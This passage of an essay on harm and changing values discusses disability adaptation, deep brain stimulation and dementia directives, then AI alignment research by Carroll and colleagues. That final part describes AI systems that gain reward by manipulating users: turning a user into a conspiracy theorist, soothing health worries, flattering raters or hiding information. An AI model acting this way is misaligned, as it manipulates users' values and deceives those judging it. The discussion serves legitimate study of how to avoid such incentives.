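| Expected future happiness | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| Pleasure in everyday activities | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

The paralysed people were less happy than the comparison group, so the study does not show that they had fully adapted. Readers were surprised that the paralysed people rated their happiness above the middle of the scale so soon after such an injury. It is also hard to tell how much happiness they had lost, because nobody had measured it before the accidents. Their present ratings were 0.86 points below the comparison group's and 1.45 points below their own ratings of the past, which the researchers suspected nostalgia had raised.

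Panel surveys avoid this problem by questioning the same people every year, so researchers have ratings from before the disability. Richard Lucas used two of them in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007). He followed 679 people in a German survey for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after, and 272 people in a British survey for about three and a half years before and five years after. Their well-being fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little over time.

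Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found more recovery, with people regaining 30% to 50% of the well-being they had lost, according to Ness and Barclay's *Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter* (2023). But later panel studies mostly support Lucas. In 2014 Ivana Anusic, Stevie Yap and Lucas found relatively long-lasting falls in life satisfaction after disability in a Swiss panel, even after allowing for changes that come with age. In 2020 Nathan Kettlewell and colleagues reported that serious injury or illness lowered both life satisfaction and everyday mood in an Australian panel, with no sign of adaptation.

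People vary widely around these averages. Ness and Barclay describe a small study that followed 17 people with spinal cord injuries for four and a half years. Five reported a consistently high quality of life, six coped well after struggling at first, two were unstable, and four reported a consistently low quality of life. Anyone who assumes that a newly injured person will become content could easily be wrong.

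### Why do patients and the public disagree?

Healthy people expect kidney failure or paraplegia to make them much unhappier than patients with these conditions report being. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, attribute this gap partly to people failing to predict that they will adapt. Someone who imagines losing the use of her legs thinks about walking and forgets that she will spend most of a typical day thinking about other things.

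The patients might instead be using the scale differently. A woman who has been through a terrible year may call an ordinary day an 8 when she would once have called it a 6. Loewenstein and Ubel's research group tested this by asking people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. If illness had shifted the patients' use of the scale, they should have rated these circumstances higher too. They did not, and they also ranked their own condition as less severe relative to the others. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their moods whenever a handheld computer beeped, and the two groups' moods differed only slightly over a week. These results make it likely that many patients really adapt emotionally, whatever the panels show about average life satisfaction.

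Yet the same patients would give up a great deal to be cured. Researchers asked people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, to imagine they had ten years to live and say how much of that time they would trade for normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months. Health economists call this measure a time trade-off. It values 120 months with a colostomy the same as 102 healthy months, so a year with one counts as 0.85 of a healthy year. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining lives. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things that measures of mood leave out, such as the range of activities open to them.

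Better predictions do not remove this gap. In another experiment, people rated life with paraplegia or an amputation more highly after thinking about how their feelings about past events had faded. But the same exercise did not reduce how much life other participants would give up, or the risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. So someone can expect to be happy after a change and still be willing to sacrifice a great deal to prevent it.

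*Misremembering Colostomies?* (Dylan Smith and colleagues, 2006) compared current colostomy patients with former patients whose normal bowel function had returned. The former patients gave life with a colostomy a lower value than current patients did. They had experienced both conditions, as Mill's competent judges must, but recovery had apparently changed their judgement again. They may have forgotten how well they adapted, or current patients may have been making the best of things.

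Health services have to choose whether patients or the public should judge how good or bad a state of health is. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost, prefers to have patients describe their health and the public value the states they describe. Supporters of using the public's values argue that taxpayers fund the service, that any of them could fall ill, and that people who have adapted may underrate a cure. Supporters of using patients' values reply that the public is guessing about lives it does not understand.

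Using patients' values instead of the public's gives more weight to saving patients' lives but less to curing their condition, so it is not obvious which choice would favour patients. Suppose the public values a year with a colostomy at 0.65 of a healthy year, while patients value it at 0.85. Curing someone for ten years then gains 3.5 healthy years by the public's values but only 1.5 by the patients'. Saving the life of someone who will keep her colostomy for ten years gains 6.5 by the public's values and 8.5 by the patients'. Loewenstein and Ubel think that no single measure is enough and that policymakers must combine measures in a way that depends on the decision. That seems right, but it means that health economists have no neutral scale that a theory of harm could use.

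### Barnes on being disabled and becoming disabled

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks non-disabled people should be much less confident that disability is bad for disabled people. She defends the mere-difference view, on which disability makes people different but does not by itself make them worse off. On the opposing bad-difference view, disability would tend to make people worse off even in a society that fully accommodated them.

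The mere-difference view is compatible with the panel evidence. Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, accepts that disability often makes lives go worse in present conditions, since it goes with poverty, unemployment and isolation. She also accepts that some disadvantages would remain in a just society, such as the disadvantage her own limited mobility gives her in running or lifting. But she denies that losing an option always lowers a person's well-being. For example, we do not assume that the swimmer Michael Phelps's greater physical ability makes him better off than we are.

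*What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* argues that Barnes criticizes the wrong version of the bad-difference view. The most plausible version claims only that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. Lucas's findings support this claim for the countries he studied, but they cannot separate the effects of a disability from those of how other people respond to it. The two sides could therefore accept the same data and still disagree.

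Barnes relies heavily on what disabled people say about their own lives. She points out that majorities have often wrongly dismissed what minorities said about themselves, and that this did serious harm. Kazez (2016), in *The Minority Body*, asks whose testimony should be included, and from what point in their lives. Barnes cites mostly activists, who are especially likely to see their disabilities positively. Kazez once met a young person who had just become paraplegic and would have called it an extremely bad change, though they might later have changed their mind. Barnes can answer that people in the first months are reporting the shock of losing one life before they have built another. That is plausible, but an opponent can reply that people who have adapted no longer feel what they lost.

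Barnes rejects the critics' objection that if disability were a mere difference, there would be nothing wrong with causing it. In one of her examples, a man carelessly playing with a laser after work blinds a colleague. He has interfered in the colleague's life without justification, which would be wrong even if it left her no worse off in the long run. He has also imposed transition costs on her, the losses a person suffers while adjusting to a major change.

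Ness and Barclay explain why becoming disabled can be so hard. An adult who becomes deaf loses much of her access to her native language, may have to change career, and has to learn a sign language that her family may not know. The benefits of her new life take time to arrive, because she has to stop concentrating on what she has lost, learn new skills, and wait for her brain to adapt. Lynley Adams, a teacher whose fractured pelvis left her in permanent pain, spent two years trying to come to terms with what she could no longer do before she discovered a love of writing.

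Gaining an ability can be distressing too. Mike May lost his sight at three, and surgeons partly restored it in his forties, when he was already a champion skier and had invented a navigation system for blind people. For months afterwards, the amount of visual information exhausted him. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) describes him as going from a highly capable blind man to a partially sighted man who struggled to identify cans in a shop. May's difficulties do not show that sight is bad for people, and by the same reasoning, the distress of becoming disabled does not by itself show that disability is bad for them.

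### Kahane and Savulescu's objection

Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu reply that Barnes's reasons do not explain why causing disability seems wrong. They imagine someone who is about to do something that, unknown to her, could leave her seriously disabled. A bystander could easily stop her but does nothing. He has not interfered with her, but most of us think he acted wrongly. Kahane and Savulescu think the natural explanation is that disability is bad for people. That single explanation would also cover the other cases, whereas Barnes needs a different reason for each.

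They add that hearing people seem to have every option deaf people have, and more. A deaf person cannot listen to classical music, but a hearing person can learn to sign and could also have her hearing removed.

Barnes answers that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not, so the bystander should have prevented it. She does not expect one explanation to cover every case, because people can cause disability in many ways, and consent, stigma and the relation between parent and child all matter. She considers the point about options uninformed because it ignores the distinctive sensory and social experiences that deaf people describe. She seems right that signing does not give a hearing person a deaf person's life, but it doesn't follow that the two lives are equally good.

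Barnes's answer about the bystander works because the potential victim is an adult with a life to disrupt. Cases involving infants are harder to answer. *Is It Bad to Be Disabled?* (Andrić and Wündisch, 2015) discusses two of her cases. In one, Cara values disability and has her six-month-old daughter, Daisy, undergo a painless procedure that makes her disabled for life. In the other, Daisy is disabled and Cara has her treated so that she grows up without the disability. Most people condemn the procedure and approve of the treatment. Barnes thinks both are wrong because each drastically changes a child's development without justification.

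Andrić and Wündisch consider this a serious problem for Barnes's view. She could say that the procedure is worse because it exposes Daisy to prejudice, and in her reply she insists that two acts can both be wrong without being equally wrong. But Andrić and Wündisch can imagine the same case in a society without prejudice. If the procedure still seems much worse there, Barnes has to reject that reaction. She thinks we should distrust it because people without disabilities are bad at judging disabled lives. Andrić and Wündisch accept that bias is a danger and look for arguments that don't depend on intuitions about disability. For example, many disabilities bring chronic pain or early death, and it would be surprising if conditions as varied as blindness, deafness and paralysis all had a roughly neutral effect on well-being.

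### What if the agent removed the transition costs?

Daisy has no career, friendships or language to lose, so she suffers hardly any transition costs. An agent that can alter values could put an adult in much the same position. Suppose it takes away Ada's hearing while she is living her original life. Her well-being falls from 70 to 40 in the first year, then rises to 50, 60 and 70 in the next three, so she loses 60 points in all (30, 20 and 10 in successive years). Now suppose the agent also gives her fluent sign language, replaces her love of music with a love of painting, and removes any memory of minding. Judged by the values she holds each year, her well-being stays at 70 and she loses nothing.

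If transition costs were the only harm in becoming disabled, an agent could take someone's hearing without harming her by also altering her mind to remove those costs. Barnes can still condemn the agent for interfering without consent, but this shows only that the agent wronged the person, not that it left her worse off.

Ness and Barclay discuss a similar case in which an adult consents to becoming disabled and a magic crystal ball guarantees few or no transition costs. They distrust intuitions about such remote cases, but they don't think it would be wrong to go ahead. Ada did not consent. Even if she had, we might ask whether she had wanted the new life or had only wanted the agent to stop her from missing the old one.

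They also give a reason against the change that does not depend on lost well-being. People can reasonably keep the attachments they have, as Arneson does when he refuses the pill, even if different attachments would make them better off. This explains why Ada could object beforehand to losing her music. But the agent removes her attachment along with her hearing, so her objection still counts afterwards only if we keep judging by her original values.

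Kahane and Savulescu claimed that Barnes could not explain why making someone severely cognitively disabled is worse than making her deaf. Barnes answers in a footnote that causing such a disability would rob the person of the things about herself that she holds most dear, interrupt her projects and drastically alter her personality. The same reasoning applies to any agent that eases someone's transition into a new body by changing what she cares about, because that change may be a larger loss than the transition costs it removes.

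Rehabilitation also changes what people care about. A good therapist helps a newly paralysed runner to stop dwelling on running and find something else to love. She works slowly, with his agreement, and leaves him able to grieve or refuse. If an agent could do the same work overnight at the runner's request, the speed alone would not obviously make it harmful, but the case would be very different if the agent had also caused his paralysis.

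### The patient who chose stimulation

Doctors can relieve severe Parkinson's disease by implanting electrodes deep in the brain and sending electrical pulses through them. In 2004 the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch patient who had this treatment, in a paper whose title, *Manipuleerbare wilsbekwaamheid*, means roughly "manipulable competence". The stimulation controlled his movement symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Drugs did not stabilize his mood. When his doctors reduced the stimulation, the mania subsided, but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden.

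With the stimulation off, he could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled. With it on, he could move but was manic, and would have to live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors judged him competent to decide only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose to have it switched back on and live in the psychiatric hospital, under a legal order that allowed the staff to keep him there.

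Unlike Ada, he could go back and forth between the two conditions, so his doctors could in principle have consulted him in either. They chose to ask him without stimulation, when he could understand and weigh the options. This is a reasonable way to decide who has authority over treatment, but it doesn't show that his judgement without stimulation was the right standard of well-being. That state wasn't his original one either. He gave his answer after years of a disease that may have changed what he wanted, and while experiencing one of the two options at its worst.

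His choice is still better evidence than approval while manic would have been, because the stimulation was not producing his judgement. If he would also have favoured stimulation while manic, as seems likely, the two judges agreed and there was no need to choose between them. Whether the treatment harmed him then depends on the baseline. By his own judgement, he was better off overall with stimulation than he would have been living in bed. But he was much worse off than he would have been if stimulation had relieved his symptoms without causing mania, which his doctors could not achieve.

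Such severe cases seem to be uncommon. In a 2006 review of studies of stimulation at the usual site for Parkinson's disease, Yasin Temel and colleagues found mania or a milder form of it in about 4% of patients. Researchers disagree more about subtler changes of personality. For *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2021), Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles on deep brain stimulation. They found many philosophical discussions of changes to personality and the self but very few primary studies that could support them.

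Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied that this should make philosophers more careful but does not show that the changes don't happen. They doubt that the trials Gilbert's group wants could establish whether stimulation directly causes a change in personality, because the disease and the drugs for it can also change people, and doctors often reduce those drugs after the operation. Pugh and colleagues think it matters more whether a change is morally important than whether stimulation caused it directly.

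The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. In a 2015 study, Catharine Lewis and colleagues interviewed patients and their caregivers a year after surgery. About a fifth of the 27 patients reported a change in their own personality, while more than two fifths of the caregivers reported a change in the patient's. The caregivers may have noticed something the patients could not see, or they may have mistaken renewed energy for a new character. A change in personality could also affect how patients see themselves, so we can't assume that their own reports are right.

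### Margo and the earlier Margo

In 1991, Andrew Firlik wrote about Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease whom he had met as a medical student. She said she was reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped from day to day. She painted the same picture again and again and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

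In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin adds an invented detail to Margo's case. Suppose that, when she was still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure, and she is as cheerful as ever. Dworkin thinks that respect for her and concern for her good are both reasons to follow the document.

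In his argument about Margo's good, Dworkin divides people's interests into two kinds. Experiential interests are interests in enjoying things, such as good food or a walk. Critical interests are interests in making one's life a success by one's own standards, for instance by raising children well or keeping one's independence. We can be mistaken about our critical interests, and we do not care about them only because of how they make us feel. Margo still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. But Dworkin thinks she also still has the critical interests she formed earlier, even though she has forgotten them. If she thought years of dementia would spoil her life as a whole, then in his view those years make her life worse, however much she enjoys them.

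Dworkin's argument about respect is that we let people make their own decisions, even foolish ones, so that they can shape their lives according to their own characters. Margo can no longer do that, so nothing she now says can replace the decision she made when she could. He contrasts her with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions but pleads for one when he is about to die. If the man is competent, his plea is a new decision and doctors should follow it. Margo's pleasure in her sandwiches is not a new decision about how to live. Dworkin allows that we might have other reasons to override her earlier wishes, but he thinks doing so would violate her autonomy.

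Rebecca Dresser answered him in *Dworkin on Dementia* in 1995. She doubts that most people care as much as he supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape. Many take each day as it comes and might be quite willing to end up like Margo. Those who sign directives often know little about dementia and can't foresee what they will enjoy. A competent patient can change her mind when she learns more, but Margo's directive fixes a decision she made without the most relevant information. Dresser also thinks that if the psychological connection between the earlier and later Margo is too weak, the earlier Margo may have had no more right to decide for the later one than for a stranger. McMahan's discount for weak psychological connections is less radical, since it would only reduce the earlier Margo's stake in the later Margo's life.

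Dresser would have doctors attend mainly to what the patient now enjoys and what distresses her. This protects Margo from the judgment of a former self who no longer exists. It also makes her life easy to improve, since someone who has lost her larger aims has fewer ways to be disappointed. By the same test, Nagel's man with the mind of an infant would be doing well, and the test gives no reason to regret his injury. Dresser can reply that she is deciding how to treat Margo now, not whether dementia harmed her. This seems the best reply, and it allows someone to think both that dementia was a disaster for Margo and that doctors should cure her pneumonia.

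Agnieszka Jaworska thinks that Dworkin and Dresser both underestimate many patients. In her 1999 paper *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it. People who value something think it worth wanting and would consider it a loss to stop caring about it. They may also measure their own worth by it. People can value things without a grasp of their whole lives. One of Jaworska's examples is a man with Alzheimer's disease, called Dr. B by researchers, who dismissed most activities at his day centre as filler but was proud to take part in a research project, which he considered a serious use of his time.

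Dr. B could not have organized the project or remembered all its details. Jaworska thinks he could still supply the starting points for decisions, and that the people around him should help him act on them. If Jaworska is right, a patient may form critical interests after the disease begins, and Dworkin's reason for obeying her earlier self does not then apply. Jaworska's argument does not cover patients who no longer value anything in this sense. We would have to know more about Margo to say whether she values her painting as Dr. B valued his research, or only enjoys it.

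For the same reason, Ada's case differs from Margo's in more than degree. Ada values her stamps, understands her past and can plan for the future. Under Dworkin's argument about autonomy, her present decisions replace her earlier ones, as they do for the Jehovah's Witness who changes his mind. Only his argument about critical interests could count against the stamps, and then we have to ask whether she still has the interests the agent removed.

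### What prior consent can settle

Consent can make a large difference to whether someone was wronged. A surgeon who amputates a patient's leg at her request does not wrong her as an attacker who cut it off would. An advance directive can appoint a relative to make decisions, rule out particular treatments, record what a person cared about before she changed, and authorize treatment that she may later resist. The Dutch patient's decision covered his confinement as well as his stimulation, so his doctors did not need new permission each time he was manic and wanted to leave.

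But consent doesn't settle whether the change harmed her. A small number of people with body integrity identity disorder feel that a healthy limb does not belong to their body, and some ask surgeons to amputate it. Gibson (2019), in *Elective Impairment Minus Elective Disability*, describes the dispute that followed reports in 2000 that the surgeon Robert Smith had amputated healthy limbs for two such patients. The patients' original values favoured the operation and they consented, but critics still say that it harms them by making them permanently disabled. Gibson replies that amputation causes an impairment, and that an impairment becomes a disability only when society fails to accommodate it. Defenders also say that the operation relieves distress, though the evidence consists of anecdotes, case reports and small studies.

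Sabine Müller, one of the critics, points out that amputation would be irreversible even if a new therapy later changed the patient's image of her body. Such a therapy would create a choice between removing the leg and changing how the patient sees her body. She may want only the amputation, although, like Ada, she would probably be glad afterwards of whichever she got. We can use her consent to decide which change we may make, but not to judge which would leave her better off.

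Consent given beforehand also comes from someone who has not yet lived the new life. According to L. A. Paul, some transformative experiences are so unlike anything a person has known that she can't assign them a value in advance. Chang doubts that such experiences are common, because we can usually know roughly what something will be like. Better information might therefore resolve much of Dresser's complaint about directives. It would not resolve the problem of changing preferences, since a perfectly informed woman could still hate the thought of a life she would love once she was living it.

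A Dutch euthanasia case shows that an advance directive can depend on a judgement the patient is no longer able to make. A woman with Alzheimer's disease had written that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. By 2016 she was 74, lived in a nursing home, and sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. A doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and her family held her down when she woke during the lethal injection. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may sometimes act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia. The ruling could not establish what the woman who wrote the request would have counted as the right time, because she had left that judgement to her later self, who could no longer make it.

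A clearer directive would have avoided this problem, but it would not have shown that her earlier values should prevail. We follow such a document over a patient's present wishes only if we already think that the person who signed it has authority over the person who now objects. With dementia, the usual argument for this is that the signer was competent and the patient is not. But an agent can alter someone's values and leave her fully competent. Suppose Ada had signed a document asking doctors to restore her love of music if anyone took it away. After she had been changed into a contented stamp collector, she could understand that document, revoke it and sign another forbidding them to change her back.

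## What baseline can be given to an AI system that influences its users?

Ada's revoked document has an everyday counterpart. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether the assistant should obey the earlier or the later Alice. They also consider an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction, which learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she eats fast food contentedly and without guilt, though the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

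A doctor can take such cases one at a time, but developers have to train a system to maximize something. Whatever they pick will favour some of a person's values over others, whether or not they notice. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model that shows which values each choice favours.

### A model of a person whose values can change

Engineers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the situations that can arise, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function never changes, just as each person's utility function is fixed in the causal definitions of harm discussed earlier.

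Carroll and colleagues include the person's cognitive state in their model. This state covers everything about her that affects how she evaluates what the system does, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can change both the situation and her cognitive state, so an act that scores badly by her values beforehand may score well by her values afterwards. If no policy is best by every reward function she could come to have, they call the problem normatively ambiguous.

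In this model, a person's reward function is whatever a good learning technique would infer about how she now evaluates the system's actions. This is not the same as her well-being. Existing techniques also capture the effects of hunger, bias and ignorance, and might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. A low score therefore shows that she disapproves, or would disapprove, of what the system does, but we need a further argument to show that it harms her.

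Carroll and colleagues argue that a single reward function that treats the person's cognitive state as part of the situation, though it might seem simpler, still requires someone to decide whether yesterday's act should get the score she gave it yesterday or the one she gives it today.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps or restores his original values. Under his original values, showing the content scores −100 per step and doing nothing scores 10, even after he has become a conspiracy theorist. Under his altered values, showing the content scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100.

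Suppose the developers train the system to maximize Bob's approval from moment to moment. The first piece of content scores −100, because Bob still has his original values when the system shows it to him, but every later piece scores 100. Over two steps, influencing him gives a total of 0 and leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. So if the horizon is longer than two steps, the system does best by making Bob a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one.

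| Total over ten steps | Bob left alone | Bob always shown the content |
|---|---|---|
| By his original values | 100 | −1,000 |
| By his altered values | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| By the values he holds at each step | 100 | 800 |

A defender of moment-by-moment approval might say the scores are wrong. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, the first step should score far below −100 under his original values, low enough to outweigh all the later approval. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores to compensate, and the two Bobs would keep adjusting their scores in response to each other. This is a good answer if the Bobs are choosing their scores strategically, but Bob's dread might really be that strong. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions score what the system does at each step and can't directly express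 a preference about which values to have, such as Bob's.

### Whose values could the system satisfy?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give such a system. Five of them differ in the standard of evaluation.

Scoring every step by a person's initial values seems to remove the incentive to change those values, since changing them can't alter the score, but it may also trap people in the values they had at the start. Developers do something similar when they learn what a user wants and then train a system to satisfy those fixed preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his values, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking would keep encouraging that thinking. Learning his values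 again every few months might not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same encouragement.

This objective can also push people away from their initial values. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet into Derek, whose greatest ambition is to write poetry and who will hate it once he does. A system that optimizes for his initial values should push him into poetry and keep him there. Derek then scores his life at −10 a step, and that score could be arbitrarily low without changing the system's best policy.

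The moment-by-moment objective scores each step by the values the person holds at that step. It assumes that whoever lives through a moment should judge it, which is close to Bykvist's reason for scoring each life by the values held in it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks work roughly this way, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case reflects a broader pattern. Their simplified setting has two sets of values and no way back from the second. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every best policy changes the person's values.

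Ada's scores meet this condition. Suppose her year with the agent scores 20, because she still judges it by her original values, and each later year with the stamps scores 90. Left alone, she would score 70 a year. Over three years, her total is 200 if she is altered and 210 if she is left alone. Over four years, the totals are 290 and 280, so a system that plans four years ahead will alter her.

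The final-values objective scores everything by the values the person ends up with. This has some appeal because people often judge an experience better in retrospect, but it doesn't stop the system from changing those values to raise its score. Even with a single step, Bob's system does best by converting him, since the converted Bob will give the score. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots from human feedback, in which people compare complete responses after reading them. A chatbot can do better in these comparisons by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information, without improving its answer.

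Another objective scores each step by the values the person would have had at that point without the system. This allows for natural change, so it avoids the trap that initial values create. However, it doesn't reward helping people improve beyond how they would have developed anyway, and it still leaves some reasons to influence them. Without the system, Derek would have kept his ambition, so the system still makes him a miserable poet. A reader who enjoys clickbait at first may become disillusioned by it. Without the clickbait he would have kept his taste for it, so the system goes on serving it even though he no longer enjoys it.

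Finally, developers could treat one set of values as correct. They might correct for someone's known biases, or try to work out what she would want if she knew more and thought faster, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed. This works well if the developers choose well, but which values to choose is the problem we started with. Even correct values might not be safe from change, since the system could satisfy them best by changing the person, as it does with Derek.

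Carroll and colleagues use another character, Diana, to show why no formula can settle this choice. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want, but once she is energetic she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The possible actions, their effects and all the scores are the same as in Bob's case, so any objective based only on these has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone.

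One could object that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases. Exercise is good for Diana's health, while Bob is acquiring false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues agree that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubt that developers could collect every relevant fact for a system that deals with all of life. If health and truth are what distinguish the cases, developers also have to decide that they matter and how much, which means judging by an objective standard instead of by Bob's or Diana's own values.

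### Can we restrict influence instead?

The other three objectives limit what the system may do to people. The strictest permits only policies under which the person's values develop with the same probabilities as they would have without the system. Within that limit, the system maximizes approval from moment to moment. This removes the incentive to convert Bob, but in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy left is to do nothing. It would also rule out a maths tutor who gave a pupil a love of maths. Since beliefs are part of a person's cognitive state, the limit might even stop a system from telling someone a true and important fact, because learning it would change how she evaluates things.

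A different restriction is to let the system plan only one step ahead, so that it can't gain from any change it makes to later approval. Bob is then safe as long as he starts with his original values. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so a system with a short horizon shows it, while one with a longer horizon might stop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

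A longer horizon therefore gives the system time to use kinds of influence that take many steps, and to benefit from them, but it also includes drawbacks that appear later. The best length depends on the kind of influence and on how soon its drawbacks affect the score. A very short horizon also makes a system less useful, and it may not be obvious whether a system really ignores the future.

The last objective requires agreement among all the reward functions the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every one of these functions scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one for which no alternative scores higher on one function without scoring lower on another. This objective permits influence when all the person's possible selves would welcome it, and Carroll and colleagues say it guarantees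 that no self is harmed.

Bob's scores show why this may leave the system with nothing to do. Replacing one step of inaction with one step of conspiracy content lowers the total by 110 by his original values and raises it by 200 by his altered values. The size of the gain is irrelevant, because a loss by either set of values is enough to rule out a policy. Showing Bob the content only occasionally, or with a small probability, doesn't help, since any chance of it lowers the expected total by his original values. Inaction is the only policy that passes, even though it is the worst possible one by his altered values.

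The table shows what the best policy under each objective does to Bob and Derek, both of whom start with their original values.

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Initial values | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Values held at each step | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone |
| Final values | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Makes him a poet until the last step |
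| Values he would have had anyway | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged values | Depends on the values chosen | Depends on the values chosen |
| No influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| One-step horizon | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Agreement of all his possible values | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Under the final-values objective, the system keeps Derek writing poetry he hates, then stops just early enough for his old ambition to return, so that he ends up approving of what he wrote. Only the no-influence and agreement objectives leave both men alone without requiring anyone to choose the right values, but they also require the trainer to leave Diana on the couch.

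Another problem is that the agreement rule counts every set of values that a person could come to have under some policy, including values that only the system could give them. If the system could turn Bob into someone who hated all help, that possible Bob could veto any help for the actual Bob. A system that can alter people in more ways gives more possible selves a veto, so a more capable system may have fewer permitted actions. We might exclude selves that only an outrageous alteration could create, but then we would need another way to decide which alterations are outrageous.

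The effect of the inaction rule also depends on when the system starts, because the rule protects whatever life the person has at that point. It would have stopped an agent from altering Ada, but it would also stop a system introduced a year later from restoring her old values.

### The "no system" baseline

Three of these objectives compare the person with how she would have been if the system had done nothing: the objective based on the values she would have had anyway, the ban on influence, and the agreement rule. Carroll and colleagues also use this baseline to define influence. On their definition, a system influences a person's values if her values develop with different probabilities than they would under a policy of always doing nothing. This is a version of the leave-alone default that concerns her values instead of her well-being, so we can use it to show that a system changed someone,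 but not that it made her worse off.

People change even without the system, so the baseline changes over time. To know whether a chatbot influenced a teenager, we would have to predict how she would have developed without it, under the influence of friends, school and other software. Much of that development could be bad. If she was about to join a cult and the chatbot talked her out of it, the baseline would include her joining. Distance from the baseline may be a sensible warning sign, but using it to measure harm would mean counting the chatbot's help as harm.

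Some people also use a system because they want it to change them. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which may be built mainly to influence their users for the better. A patient who asks a chatbot for help with his fear of crowds wants to end up less afraid than he would have been without it.

A third difficulty is that there may be no single option that counts as inaction. A recommender has to show users something, and even a chronological list influences them. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the "do nothing" option and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

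Choosing a baseline is harder for a system that someone uses constantly. Suppose Omar has written everything with an AI assistant for five years, and his well-being is 65. If its makers switched it off tomorrow, he would struggle and his well-being would fall to 50. If it only corrected his spelling from now on, he would slowly regain his skills and reach 68. If he had never had it, he would have become a better writer and would now be at 72. The assistant therefore benefits him by 15 compared with switching it off, but harms him by 3 compared with only correcting his spelling and by 7 compared with never having had it. Each alternative is a reasonable reading of "no influence". A company would be tempted to choose switching the assistant off as the baseline, which would let it claim a greater benefit as Omar became more dependent.

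If the assistant were unavailable, Omar might also switch to a rival product. Using that as the baseline would bring back the preemption problem, since one company's influence would seem harmless whenever another company would have done something worse. When nearly everyone uses such systems, the systems also shape the people Omar talks to, so we can't work out what his life would be like without the system just by removing his own account.

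Carroll and colleagues think the inaction baseline is still useful for theoretical analysis, and advise more caution about influence where inaction is hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it applies most to systems that people use all day, whose makers have the least reason to follow it.

### Protecting a delicate state

Another approach removes the incentive to manipulate people without restricting every effect on them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt use the term "delicate state" for parts of the world that a system should not use as a means to an end. A person's values are a natural example, because it is hard to specify in a reward function how they should develop, and a system could easily change them if it tried.

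Farquhar, Carey and Everitt draw a diagram of how the system's actions affect its score. An action can raise the score directly, as when the system finds Bob an article he already wants, or through the delicate state, as when it changes what Bob wants and then supplies it. They train the system to count only the effects that don't pass through the delicate state, by calculating its score as if Bob's values had developed independently of its choices. In the conspiracy example, the system would keep scoring the content at −100 a step over any horizon, because it no longer gets credit for the conversion. Carroll and colleagues therefore group this proposal with the objective that uses the values a person would have had anyway.

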